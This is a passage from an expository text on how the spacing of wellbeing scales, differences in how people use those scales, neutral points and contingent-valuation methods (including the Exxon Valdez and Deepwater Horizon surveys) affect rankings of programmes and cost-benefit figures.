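If one group has a larger share of people above every step, it has the higher average on every scale that preserves the order of the answers, because every step has a positive size. If each group leads at some steps, we can give either one the higher average by making the steps where it leads large enough. Likewise, if the effect of income or unemployment on wellbeing has the same sign at every step, no new set of order-preserving values can reverse that sign.

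Whether Americans became happier on average between 1973 and 2006 depends on the relative size of the steps. As national income per head rose over that period, the share of Americans who were "very happy" fell, but so did the share who were "not too happy". If the steps are equal, average happiness fell slightly, because the "very happy" share fell 2.11 times as much as the "not too happy" share. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", average happiness rose. But Kaiser and Vendrik found no set of values that made the rise statistically significant, even when they shrank the upper step to zero.

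Bond and Lang did obtain a significant rise from the same data, because their method also lets happiness change among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider a reversal highly speculative if assigning new values to the answers can't produce it. Later evidence supports their view. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked British respondents to choose a whole number and then mark their exact position on a continuous scale. The two measures gave nearly identical estimates of how income, age, unemployment and other characteristics relate to life satisfaction.

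The condition is much harder to meet when comparing programmes. Suppose programme A lifts 10 people from 3 to 5 and programme B lifts 15 people from 8 to 9. If the steps are equal, A adds 20 points and B adds 15. But the ranking depends on the sizes of the steps, as in the council's choice earlier, because A moves more people across the steps from 3 to 5 and B moves more across the step from 8 to 9. The same problem arises whenever each programme moves more people than the other across some step.

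### A measure of unequal steps

Knowing that some scale would reverse a result is not very useful if that scale is absurd. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore measure how far a scale departs from equal steps with a number they call C:

C = standard deviation of the step sizes / largest possible standard deviation

The standard deviation is largest when one step covers the whole range and the others are zero. C is therefore 0 when the steps are equal and 1 in that case. On a 0 to 10 scale whose ten steps add up to 10, the largest possible standard deviation is 3. A scale with nine steps of 0.9 and one of 1.9, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a C of 0.1.

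In the choice between A and B, suppose the step from 8 to 9 is worth 1.5 ordinary steps. B then adds 22.5, which is more than A's 20. The ten steps now add up to 10.5. Their standard deviation is 0.15 and the largest possible is 3.15, so C is 0.15 / 3.15, or about 0.05.

An even smaller departure can produce a tie if several steps change a little instead of one step changing a lot. If the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 shrink to 0.89, the step from 8 to 9 grows to 1.18, and every other step grows to 1.01, each programme adds about 17.75. This scale has a C of about 0.026, and A wins on any scale with a lower C.

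### How respondents space the numbers

To find out which values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Respondents answered a life satisfaction question, then saw a line with 0 and 10 fixed at its ends. They moved sliders for the numbers 1 to 9 until the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout would not suggest an answer. Before placing the sliders, respondents had to reproduce an uneven scale to show that they understood the task.

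Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174, with a 95% interval from 0.161 to 0.187. This average is corrected for people who left sliders close to where they started. It also counts C as 0 for people whose sliders were nearly even and who confirmed that they meant the gaps to be equal. About 36% of respondents wanted equal gaps, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. For comparison, random slider positions have an average C of about 0.3.

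Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures mild, but a C of 0.174 is not trivial, because a scale with one step about three times as large as each of the others has the same C.

The slider task also has an obvious weakness. People may space the sliders evenly because the numbers are evenly spaced, whatever they were thinking when they rated their lives. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore compared it with three other methods:

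- They told a random group to treat the scale as having equal steps, and compared its answers with those of people who got no such instruction. The implied C was 0.119.
- They asked people to rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10, then asked for the measurements in ordinary units. C was about 0.14 for height and between 0.17 and 0.24 for weight. This applies to wellbeing only if people use such scales in much the same way for different subjects.
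- They analysed a survey by J. Correa Mackliff, in which 508 people in Britain estimated the size of each gap directly. The average C was 0.124.

All of these methods rule out perfectly equal steps but suggest that the steps differ only modestly. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat values of C between 0.15 and 0.20 as the plausible range.

B beats A on some scales in this range, but the survey does not show that B wins, because C measures the size of a departure and not its direction. If the step from 8 to 9 is worth half an ordinary step, C is again about 0.05, but B adds only 7.5 points and A wins easily. To choose between the programmes, we need to know which steps are larger.

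The average positions that respondents gave each number offer some evidence, shown in the last two rows of the table.

| Scale | C | Programme A | Programme B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal steps | 0 | 20 | 15 | A |
| Cheapest scale that produces a tie | 0.026 | 17.75 | 17.75 | Tie |
| Step from 8 to 9 worth 1.5 ordinary steps | 0.048 | 20 | 22.5 | B |
| Step from 8 to 9 worth half an ordinary step | 0.053 | 20 | 7.5 | A |
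| Average slider positions, April 2026 | 0.03 | 20.5 | 14.1 | A |
| Average positions from Correa Mackliff's gap estimates | 0.075 | 17.7 | 18.9 | B |

In the slider survey, the steps that matter here are nearly equal on average, and A comes out well ahead. In Correa Mackliff's survey, the steps grow steadily towards the top, with the last step twice as large as the first, and B comes out slightly ahead. Two reasonable ways of asking people about their own scales therefore lead to different choices of programme.

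Both average scales have a much lower C than the typical respondent's scale, because people depart from equal steps in different directions and these differences partly cancel out. If the people a programme helps are equally varied, the plausible range may exaggerate the error in their average. But averaging won't remove a tendency that most people share, such as the larger steps near the top in Correa Mackliff's data.

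### Behaviour, response times and medians

Some of the other evidence comes from what people do later. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a 2022 study by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, which found a nearly linear relationship between people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health and whether they later quit them. If each extra point of job satisfaction reduces the chance of leaving by about the same amount, equal steps on the scale are a natural explanation.

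Another possible explanation is that the urge to quit rises faster at low levels of satisfaction, and an uneven reporting function hides this. Bond and Lang also warn that tying a happiness scale to an outcome makes the results depend on which outcome is chosen. For instance, a scale that fits quitting may not fit suicide. They ask why we wouldn't study the outcome directly if we trust it enough to calibrate the scale.

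In 2023, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed using the time people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so someone who instantly picks "rather happy" is probably well above the boundary, while someone who hesitates is probably close to it. Response times therefore give information about differences between people who choose the same answer, which Bond and Lang treat as unknown. The method addresses their objection without assuming a bell curve, but it depends on how reliably hesitation indicates closeness to a boundary.

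Another option is to compare medians instead of averages. If the median person in one group is happier than the median person in another, no order-preserving change of scale can alter that. This makes the median attractive for describing populations, but it is a poor objective for most programmes. In a town where the median answer is 7, neither A nor B changes the median, because A's participants stay below 7 and B's stay above it. Maximising the median would therefore give no reason to fund either programme.

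### What happens to published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur applied C to research on life satisfaction and happiness published in 30 leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. They found 97 suitable papers and reproduced 73, since the other 24 had missing or protected data. The 73 papers contain 28,522 coefficients, each of which estimates how wellbeing differs with some factor, such as income or marriage, when other factors are held constant. For each coefficient, they searched for the scale with the lowest C among those that would reverse its sign.

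About 60% of the coefficients change sign on at least one order-preserving scale. If C must stay within the plausible range, the share falls to about 25%. However, 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers did not report, and many of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Among the statistically significant results that the papers discuss, almost none change sign on a plausible scale.

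Individual findings differ widely in how easily a change of scale can reverse them. Paul Dolan and colleagues found that the 2012 Olympics raised life satisfaction in London, and no order-preserving scale reverses this. Richard Layard and colleagues found that education goes with higher life satisfaction when other factors are held constant. This result is significant at the 1% level, but a scale with a C of just 0.049 reverses it.

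At the same statistical strength, results from randomised trials, policy reforms and natural experiments are about 9 percentage points less likely to be reversible than results about personal characteristics. Running a trial therefore makes the sign of a programme's effect more secure, but not the programme's ranking against others.

When the original evidence is weak, a result's statistical significance is less stable than its sign. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. About 85% of results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance on some plausible scale, whereas 95% of results with a p-value below 0.001 stay significant on every order-preserving scale.

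Other survey measures have the same problem. Kaiser and Lepinteur could reverse the sign of about 41% of the wellbeing coefficients published in the five most prestigious economics journals with some order-preserving scale, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust. Economists who reject life satisfaction data because the steps may be unequal should be just as suspicious of survey measures that their profession readily accepts.

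### Trade-offs between jobs and income

Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effects of unemployment and income in nine studies that measured both. If the steps on the wellbeing scale are assumed to be equal, unemployment is associated with wellbeing about 0.39 standard deviations lower on average. Household income about 2.7 times as high (one unit on a natural log scale) is associated with wellbeing about 0.16 standard deviations higher.

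Averaged across the studies, the ratio of unemployment's effect to income's effect ranges from about −2 to −5 on plausible scales, and from about −1 to −10 if any order-preserving scale is allowed. All of these ratios are negative, because unemployment lowers wellbeing and income raises it, but they imply very different sums of money. At a ratio of −2, offsetting unemployment takes extra income of e² − 1, or 6.4 times the household's current income. At −5, it takes e⁵ − 1, or 147 times. The second figure is not realistic, because it extends the relationship between income and wellbeing far beyond ordinary incomes. But converting wellbeing into money with this formula turns a moderate error in the ratio into a very large error in the sum.

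The problem is smaller but still serious in a single large dataset. Kaiser and Lepinteur analysed about 1.2 million answers to Gallup's Cantril ladder from 2008 to 2017. Unemployed Americans placed themselves 0.662 of a rung lower than otherwise similar people, and people with one unit more log income placed themselves 0.402 of a rung higher. The ratio of these differences is −1.647, so compensating someone for unemployment would take an extra 4.19 times their income (e^1.647 − 1), or about $226,000 a year at the median income of $54,000. This assumes that unemployment and income cause the differences in ladder scores.

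No order-preserving scale makes unemployment look beneficial in these data. But if C can be as high as 0.20, the ratio can range from −1.494 to −1.913, and the compensation from about $186,000 to $312,000 a year. These are the extremes among all scales with that C, and the true figure may well be closer to the middle.

Survey data can give a government good reason to believe that unemployment makes people less satisfied and income makes them more satisfied, even if the steps on the scale are somewhat uneven. The data are a much weaker guide to how much income a job is worth. If a scheme costs $250,000 a year for each person it keeps in work, its benefits exceed its costs under some plausible spacings of the steps but not under others, so the government also needs a rule for choosing when the results differ.

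## Whether different people use the scale in the same way

Two people can give different scores to equally good lives even if each spaces the numbers evenly. Ann may call an ordinary, comfortable year a 7 when Ben would call the same year a 6. She may also use most of the scale for ups and downs that Ben fits into two or three points. The first difference makes it hard to tell from their scores who is better off, and the second makes it hard to tell who gains more from a change.

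### Shift and stretch

We can describe both habits with one equation:

report = shift + stretch × welfare

"Welfare" here means the score the average respondent would give in the same situation. On this definition, the average shift is 0 and the average stretch is 1.

Suppose Ann has a shift of 1, Ben has a shift of 0, and both have a stretch of 1. If Ann's welfare is 5 and Ben's is 5.5, she reports 6 and he reports 5.5, so she looks better off although she is worse off. But if each gains 2 points of welfare, both reports rise by 2.

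Suppose Ann has a shift of 3 and a stretch of 0.5, while Ben has a shift of −3 and a stretch of 1.5. At a welfare of 6 both report 6, so their reports don't reveal that they use the scale differently. One programme would raise Ann's welfare to 8, and another would raise Ben's to 7. Ann's report would rise by 1 and Ben's by 1.5, so an optimiser would fund Ben's programme, even though it would raise welfare by only half as much.

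As long as each person's shift and stretch stay fixed, the change in the total score is the sum of each person's stretch times their change in welfare. Ben's stretch is three times Ann's, so the total unintentionally gives his welfare three times the weight of hers. In a large programme, differences in stretch mostly cancel out if they are unrelated to who takes part or who benefits. They cause errors when one programme's participants have larger stretches than another's, or when the people who gain most from a programme also have unusual stretches.

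### Questions with the same answer for everyone

A high wellbeing score could come from a good life or from a habit of answering high, and wellbeing answers alone can't distinguish the two. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, address this with calibration questions, which are meant to have the same true answer for everyone. If two people look at the same grey circle and one rates its darkness 50 out of 100 while the other rates it 70, they are probably using the scale differently.

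In a 2022 survey on Mechanical Turk, Americans rated their lives on a slider from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions. Nine questions were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is, and nine described situations involving memory, access to information, or crime. Of the 5,970 people who finished, the analysis included the 3,358 who passed quality checks and gave their demographic details.

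The common scale is the average rating of each calibration question. Suppose three circles have average ratings of 30, 50 and 70, and one respondent rates them 50, 60 and 70. This person's ratings equal 35 + 0.5 × the average rating, so their stretch is 0.5. Real answers are noisier, and even 18 questions are too few to correct one person's score reliably. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimate how much shifts and stretches vary across the sample, and correct averages and relationships instead of individual scores.

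One study finds that people differ both in how high they score the same situation (their "shift") and in how far their score moves for the same gain (their "stretch"). Measured at a score of about 60 out of 100, shifts have a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Over a third of the time, shift alone would make two randomly chosen people in the same situation differ by more than a point on a 0 to 10 scale. About 95% of stretches lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so the same gain could move one person's score four times as far as another's.

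Most of this variation is between people with similar backgrounds, since demographic characteristics explain only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% in stretches. Comparisons between large groups should therefore be less affected, but some groups do differ. Unemployed people have an average stretch 0.13 higher than otherwise similar full-time workers. People who attend religious services more than once a week have an average stretch about 0.20 lower than people who never attend. A programme run through churches could therefore look about a fifth less effective than an equally good one for people who never go to church.

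The correction assumes that people use the scale for wellbeing as they use it, on average, for the calibration questions. The direct evidence for this is modest. People who gave higher ratings to circles and lines also tended to rate their lives higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. Real differences between lives would weaken this correlation even if the assumption were true. Tests with height and weight are more encouraging. Respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and also reported it in feet and inches. The standardised relationship between the two was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after it, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

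Habits that apply to every topic account for about three fifths of the differences in scale use, so the correction leaves much of the difference in place. It also converts everyone's answers to the average respondent's scale, which may have unequal steps.

### What the correction changes

| Estimate, on a 0 to 100 scale | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average life satisfaction | 65.9 | 66.9 |
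| Life satisfaction: unemployed compared with full-time workers | −8.3 | −9.2 |
| Life satisfaction: household income 2.7 times as high | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Freedom from anxiety: married compared with never married | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Freedom from anxiety: each step up in religious attendance, from 0 to 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Variance of life satisfaction | 662 | 274 |

The life satisfaction results barely change, but the apparent link between religious attendance and freedom from anxiety halves. Benjamin and colleagues trace this difference to the average score on each question. American groups use the scale similarly for things with average ratings near 70, but differently for things rated near 55. Life satisfaction averages 66 in their sample and freedom from anxiety averages 54. The average life satisfaction in GiveWell's bed net calculation was 4.95 out of 10, so the small change found for American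 life satisfaction may not apply to the people bed net charities serve.

Even small changes in these figures matter when an optimiser uses their ratio. With the earlier formula for trading jobs against income, the uncorrected figures imply that offsetting unemployment takes an extra 4.1 times a household's income. The three corrections that Benjamin and colleagues try give 5.1, 3.0 and 2.7 times. Some of this spread is probably chance, because the standard errors on the unemployment figures are about 1.5 points.

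Removing random error and differences in scale use reduces the variance of life satisfaction by more than half. About four fifths of this reduction comes from removing random error and one fifth from removing differences in scale use. Anyone who measures inequality in wellbeing by the spread of raw scores will therefore greatly overstate it.

Random assignment gives a trial's treatment and control groups the same average shift and stretch, but the measured average gain can still be wrong. Suppose half the treated patients have a stretch of 1.5 and gain 2 points of welfare, while the other half have a stretch of 0.5 and gain nothing. The true average gain is 1, but the measured average is 1.5. If the patients with the smaller stretch had gained the 2 points instead, the measured average would have been 0.5. The measured gain is also wrong if the treatment changes how people use the scale.

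### Cost, samples and poorer countries

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being" in November 2025. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1*, calls it a major methodological innovation, and Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, calls it "an extraordinary paper". Both rated it 95 out of 100 overall, according to The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*.

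Prati's main practical worry, in the longer text that The Unjournal published, is that a national survey has room for two or three calibration questions at most. It isn't clear how well the correction works with so few, and estimating both a shift and a stretch requires at least two.

Kaiser would like more diverse and reliable samples. Respondents on Mechanical Turk are younger and better educated than Americans in general, and more than two in five of those who finished the survey were left out of the analysis. A revised version of the paper, still forthcoming when the evaluations appeared, adds a large representative sample of Americans.

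The Unjournal lists whether the method works in poorer countries as an open question. Sliders and shaded circles may be awkward for people who rarely use screens or numerical scales, so their answers might reflect both how they use the scale and how well they understood the task.

### Anchoring vignettes

An older method of correcting for differences in how people use the scale, set out by Gary King and colleagues in 2004, is to describe a fictional person in a short vignette and ask everyone to rate that person's life. Suppose the person is a man with a secure job, a happy marriage and constant back pain. Ann rates his life a 7 and her own an 8, while Ben rates the man's life a 5 and his own a 6. If one point covers the same difference in welfare for both of them, Ann and Ben are equally well off, because each is one point above the same man.

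This inference assumes that Ann and Ben rate the man by the standards they use for themselves, and that they have the same life in mind. Angus Deaton doubts the second assumption. If Ben has had back pain and Ann hasn't, he may give the man a 5 because he knows how bad it is. The analyst would mistake his better understanding for a habit of answering low, and adjust Ben's own score upwards. Deaton also points out that the method can be tested, because people whose circumstances match a vignette should give themselves the same rating as the person in it.

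The survey by Benjamin and colleagues bears on this dispute because half of its calibration questions were vignettes. People's average ratings of the vignettes correlated at 0.39 with their average ratings of their own lives, compared with 0.12 for the visual questions. This may be because people have particular habits for rating wellbeing, which the visual questions don't measure, or because they fill the gaps in a vignette with details from their own lives, so that happier people imagine happier characters. The survey had told respondents to assume that everything a vignette left out was the same as in their own lives. When a follow-up survey dropped this instruction and asked about other people, the correlations were nearly the same, which suggests that people fill in such details without being told to.

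No calibration question is ideal for life satisfaction. A circle looks much the same to everyone, but asking people to rate one may miss habits of scale use that are specific to wellbeing. A vignette about life satisfaction would capture those habits, but only if respondents agree on how much weight to give family, health and money. The Happier Lives Institute reports that studies using vignettes and similar methods generally find differences in scale use too small to reverse the sign of an effect, but that researchers have rarely checked whether different methods give the same answer.

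### Adaptation or a changed scale

A person's use of the scale can also change over time. Benjamin and colleagues repeated the calibration questions with 2,472 people, typically after seven weeks. About 89% of the variation in stretches persisted, but only 55% of the variation in shifts did. Following the same people over time therefore removes only part of the error from shifts.

Suppose Ann rates her satisfaction at 6, finds a much better job, reports 8 the next month, and is back at 6 three years later. The usual explanation is adaptation, meaning that she got used to the job and is no more satisfied than before. Another is that she is still more satisfied but uses the scale differently. Now that she knows how good work can be, she may save 8 for something better still. The economist Mark Fabian calls this change in use "scale norming", and argues that because of it, people can give the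 same score every year and still say truthfully that their lives are improving.

Scale norming, in which someone gives the same feeling a different score, is different from becoming harder to please. If Ann becomes less content because her new colleagues are richer than she is, her satisfaction has really fallen, and a planner who maximises satisfaction should count the loss. The planner should not count a loss if Ann feels the same as before but reports a lower score.

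We can distinguish these cases by asking Ann today how she would rate her life before the new job. If she says 4, her old 6 corresponds to a 4 on her current scale, and she has gained 2 points. Both of today's answers include the same shift term from the earlier equation, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other.

This only works if Ann's memory is accurate. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), compared people's memories of past satisfaction with the scores they had given at the time. Happy people remembered more improvement than their old scores showed, and unhappy people remembered more decline. Prati and Senik attributed this to biased memory, but a change in Ann's scale would also produce the gap between her recorded 6 and her remembered 4. In later work, they used remembered scores to correct for rescaling and concluded that Americans'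 wellbeing had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

The forum post *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives an invented example of how much a change in people's scales could matter. A programme raises life satisfaction by 0.5, from 5 to 5.5, but participants later say that their original 5 was really a 3. Their gain would then be 2.5 points, five times the original estimate. However, this correction is too large if the control group's scale also changed. Suppose the controls still report 5 and also say that their old 5 was really a 3. They have gained 2 points without the programme, so its effect is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, as in the original estimate. Rescaling biases a controlled trial only if the programme group's scale changes by a different amount from the control group's.

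### Why a flat national average settles little

National data usually have no control group. In many countries, average life satisfaction has hardly risen over decades of economic growth, although richer people are more satisfied than poorer people at any one time. This is the Easterlin paradox, after the economist Richard Easterlin.

Suppose a country's average score is 7 in both 1975 and 2005. Average welfare may have stayed at 7 because people adapted to higher incomes or cared mainly about being richer than their neighbours. Or it may have risen from 7 to 8 while people came to report scores one point lower, on average, for the same level of welfare. The survey data would be the same in both cases. A government that believes the first explanation may stop treating growth as a way to raise wellbeing, while one that believes the second has good reason to pursue growth.

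Statistical offices could ask the same calibration questions every year and check whether the average ratings drift, which would help separate real changes in well-being from changes in how people use the scale. If people in 2035 rate the same vignettes lower than people did in 2025, they probably also give lower ratings to the same level of well-being. Steady ratings of how dark grey circles are would be weaker evidence that scale use hasn't changed, because people's standards for a satisfying life could change while their standards for darkness stayed the same.

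### Surveys of the neutral point

The neutral point, below which a life is worse than not living, also depends on how people use the scale. For example, a welfare of 2 might be neutral for both Ann and Ben, who both have a stretch of 1. If Ann's shift is 1 and Ben's is 0, the neutral point is at 3 on Ann's scale and at 2 on Ben's. Subtracting each person's neutral point from their score would remove the shift, but not differences in stretch.

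In practice, analysts use one neutral point for everyone, often chosen with little evidence. Richard Layard and colleagues put it at 0, which rules out anyone's life being worse than not living. Putting it at 5 would imply that a large share of the world's population has a life worse than not living.

In a pilot survey, the Happier Lives Institute asked 128 people in Britain at what level of life satisfaction they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead. The average answer was 1.3 out of 10. The average answer for which score means "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" was 5.3. Many people therefore seem to think that a mildly dissatisfied life is well worth living.

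The pilot report also collects earlier results. A British survey of 75 people by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues put the neutral point at about 2. A survey of 70 people by the research organisation IDinsight put it at 0.56. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked 35 people about a scale from the worst suffering to the best happiness, and the average answer was 24.9 out of 100. The table applies the answers on 0 to 10 scales to GiveWell's account of the bed net calculation, leaving out the small additions for grief and income.

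| Basis for the neutral point | People surveyed | Neutral point | WELLBYs per $1,000 from bed nets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDinsight survey | 70 | 0.56 | 73 |
| Happier Lives Institute, alive or dead | 128 | 1.3 | 61 |
| Peasgood and colleagues' survey | 75 | about 2 | 49 |
| Happier Lives Institute, neither satisfied nor dissatisfied | 128 | 5.3 | −6 |

In the last row, saving a life counts as a small loss, because the average satisfaction of 4.95 is below the assumed neutral point of 5.3. Few donors would accept that result, and the pilot's answers suggest that people don't regard 5.3 as neutral in the relevant sense. The other three rows still differ by a factor of 1.5.

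Samples this small can't narrow the range much, and answers from larger ones would still be hard to interpret. Someone who says they would rather be alive at 1 may be thinking of their children or may be afraid of dying, and neither reason shows that life at 1 is good for them. The Happier Lives Institute accepts that decision-makers need not take such answers at face value. British answers are also a doubtful guide to interpreting scores from families who receive bed nets, because those families may use the scale differently.

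## How contingent valuation produces a figure and what changes it

Contingent valuation asks people to put a money value on goods that have no market price. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Hanemann, 2005) reports that researchers had produced more than 6,000 papers and studies on it by 2005. Asking about money avoids some of the problems of wellbeing scales, because a dollar is the same sum for everyone, even if it matters less to the rich, while people decide for themselves what counts as a 7 out of 10. But the figures also depend on the method, and reasonable choices of method can change them severalfold.

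Economists can estimate the value of some goods only by surveying people. If people fish in a lake, economists can infer part of its value from what anglers spend to get there. But someone in Ohio may care about the Alaskan coast without ever visiting it. Economists call this passive use value, and it can't be inferred from what people buy or where they travel.

### The Exxon Valdez study

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The state of Alaska, which expected to sue Exxon, paid for a survey of what the damage meant to American households. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues carried out the survey and describe their method in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003).

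1. They described what people would be paying for. Interviewers explained that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no species, and that scientists expected bird numbers to recover within three to five years. Under a new programme, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, to prevent or contain another such spill.
2. They chose a one-off federal tax as the means of payment. They had also tried higher oil prices, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made petrol prices unstable, which could have distorted the answers.
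3. They asked people to vote for or against the programme at a stated cost of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random. A second vote followed, at a higher price for people who had voted in favour and a lower price for everyone else.
4. They drew a random sample of about 1,600 homes and interviewed 1,043 people face to face, a response rate of 75%.
5. They estimated willingness to pay (WTP) from the votes.
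6. They multiplied the result by 90,838,000, the number of English-speaking households in the country.

The researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, including the means of payment and the prices, and used six discussion groups and four pilot surveys. When they had no strong reason to prefer one design, they chose the one they expected to give a lower figure. For example, they showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a vote against.

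Carson and Hanemann point out that respondents to such a survey value a programme, not the environmental good alone. Someone who cares deeply about seabirds may still vote no because they doubt that escort ships would work.

### From votes to a total

A vote for the programme at $30 shows only that a household would pay at least $30. With two votes from each person, Carson and colleagues could estimate the share of households in each range of willingness to pay. The last column of the table uses the lowest amount in each household's range.

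| Willingness to pay | Share of households | Contribution to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 to $5 | 28.6% | $0.00 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| Over $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

The contributions add up to a mean of about $53.60. This figure, known as the Turnbull estimate, is a lower bound because most people would pay more than the bottom of their range. The 9% of households in the top range account for 41% of the mean.

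To get a best estimate instead of a lower bound, researchers have to assume a shape for the whole distribution of willingness to pay, including the part above $250, which the survey didn't ask about. Carson and colleagues fitted two versions of the same curve, the second of which allows for a group of people who would pay nothing.

| Summary of the same votes | Per household | National total |
| --- | --- | --- |
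| Median | $30.30 | $2.8 billion |
| Lower bound for the mean | $53.60 | $4.9 billion |
| Mean, curve with a group at zero | $79.20 | $7.2 billion |
| Mean, simple curve | $97.18 | $8.8 billion |

The original report to the state used the median, which hardly depends on the assumed curve and has a clear meaning, since about $30 is the highest tax that a majority would approve. But multiplying the median by the number of households doesn't give the total that people would pay. If three households would pay $10, $30 and $200, three times the median is $90, but together they would pay $240. An optimiser that adds up benefits therefore needs the mean. A programme costing $4 billion would fail a cost-benefit test based on the median and pass one based on any of the three means.

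The researchers also had to decide how to treat people who rejected part of the story. About 18% volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and they were much less likely to vote in favour. Adjusting for this alone raises the median from $30 to $37. Adjusting only for doubts about the escort ships raises it to $42, and adjusting only for mistaken beliefs about the size of the next spill lowers it to $27. All three together give $48. The adjustments are reasonable, but they rely on a statistical model of how people would have voted if they had believed something else.

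### When many people accept the highest price

In most studies of this kind, the choice of statistical method affects the figure. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed 120 sets of yes-or-no answers from 51 articles using six estimation methods. On tidy data built from a textbook exercise, all six methods gave between $18 and $21. The real data were much less tidy. In 22% of comparisons between prices, the share of people saying yes rose with the price, probably often by chance because few people had faced each price. Near the top of the price range, an average of 23% still said yes.

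One widely used formula gave a negative average willingness to pay in 18% of the data sets. A common correction leaves out the negative part of the curve, and its estimates were about four times as large on average. The exact factor means little because the average mixes several currencies, but Whitehead and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which of the two figures should be used in a cost–benefit analysis.

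Careful design doesn't remove the problem of the top price. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused an even larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Economists working for the American government spent more than three years developing a survey and interviewed 3,656 people face to face. Respondents voted on a one-off tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435 to prevent another such spill. The lower bound for mean willingness to pay was $153 per household. Multiplying this by 112.6 million households gives the $17.2 billion reported in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017).

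The 28% of people who voted in favour at $435 contribute 0.28 × $435, or about $122 of the $153. If the survey had stopped at $265, the other votes would have given a lower bound of about $105 and a total of $11.8 billion. If everyone voted truthfully, both totals are too low and the larger one is closer to the truth. But if some people voted yes at $435 only to show that they care about the Gulf, adding a higher price to the survey also increases the error.

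### Votes and open questions

Asking people for the most they would pay is simpler, but many have no figure in mind, and the rest may understate theirs in the hope that others will cover the cost. In a single vote on a compulsory tax, people do best to answer truthfully, as long as they think the result might matter. Voting yes at a price above their WTP could only make them pay too much, and voting no at a price below it could only deprive them of something worth the price.

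Asking people to vote yes or no on a set price gives higher figures than asking them an open question about how much they would pay. In 11 comparisons collected by Thomas Brown and colleagues in 1996, the average from yes-or-no questions was between about 1.1 and nearly 5 times the average from open questions. The theory of truthful voting supports the higher figures, but people may also agree to a price out of politeness, or take it as a hint about what the good is worth.

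In the Exxon Valdez survey, an earlier price could change how people voted on a later one. About 50% accepted $60 when it was the first price they were given, but only 26% did after first voting on $30. Among people who first voted on $120, about 46% accepted either that price or the lower price of $60. Carson and colleagues suggest that people treat the first price as an estimate of the true cost, so a higher second price looks like government waste and a lower one looks like a worse programme. If they are right, someone with a settled value could still vote differently on $60 depending on the price they saw first. The second vote makes estimates more precise but biases them downwards.

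### Hypothetical and real payments

People may also promise more money than they would actually pay. James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in 2005 and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. The mean was 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps.

A recent experiment found a gap well above both figures. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, asked people, mostly students in London, what they would give to programmes protecting 20% and 50% of the Amazon rainforest. Half first explored the forest through a virtual reality headset in a warm, humid room that smelled of rain, while the others watched a video. Within each group, some people made real donations and others only said what they would give. The analysis covers 246 participants.

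| Presentation and area protected | Hypothetical donation | Real donation | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video, 20% | £10.34 | £2.27 | 4.6 |
| Video, 50% | £17.53 | £3.56 | 4.9 |
| Virtual reality, 20% | £12.00 | £2.33 | 5.2 |
| Virtual reality, 50% | £21.35 | £4.03 | 5.3 |

Hypothetical donations were around five times the real ones, even when people were warned that such amounts tend to be overstated. But the real donations may understate what the forest is worth to people, because anyone can leave others to pay into a voluntary fund, which a compulsory tax prevents. In experiments by Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and John List, people who thought their vote had some chance of being binding voted much like people whose vote was certain to be binding. No government can run such a test on the Gulf of Mexico, so nobody knows how far the $17.2 billion differs from what Americans would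 really pay.

An overstatement has little effect on a ranking if it is the same for every option. In both the real and the hypothetical columns, people offered between 1.6 and 1.8 times as much for the larger area, so an optimiser choosing between forest programmes of different sizes would get similar relative values from either column. It could easily choose wrongly if it compared the hypothetical figures with the programmes' costs, or with figures from a survey where the bias was only 1.35.

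### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

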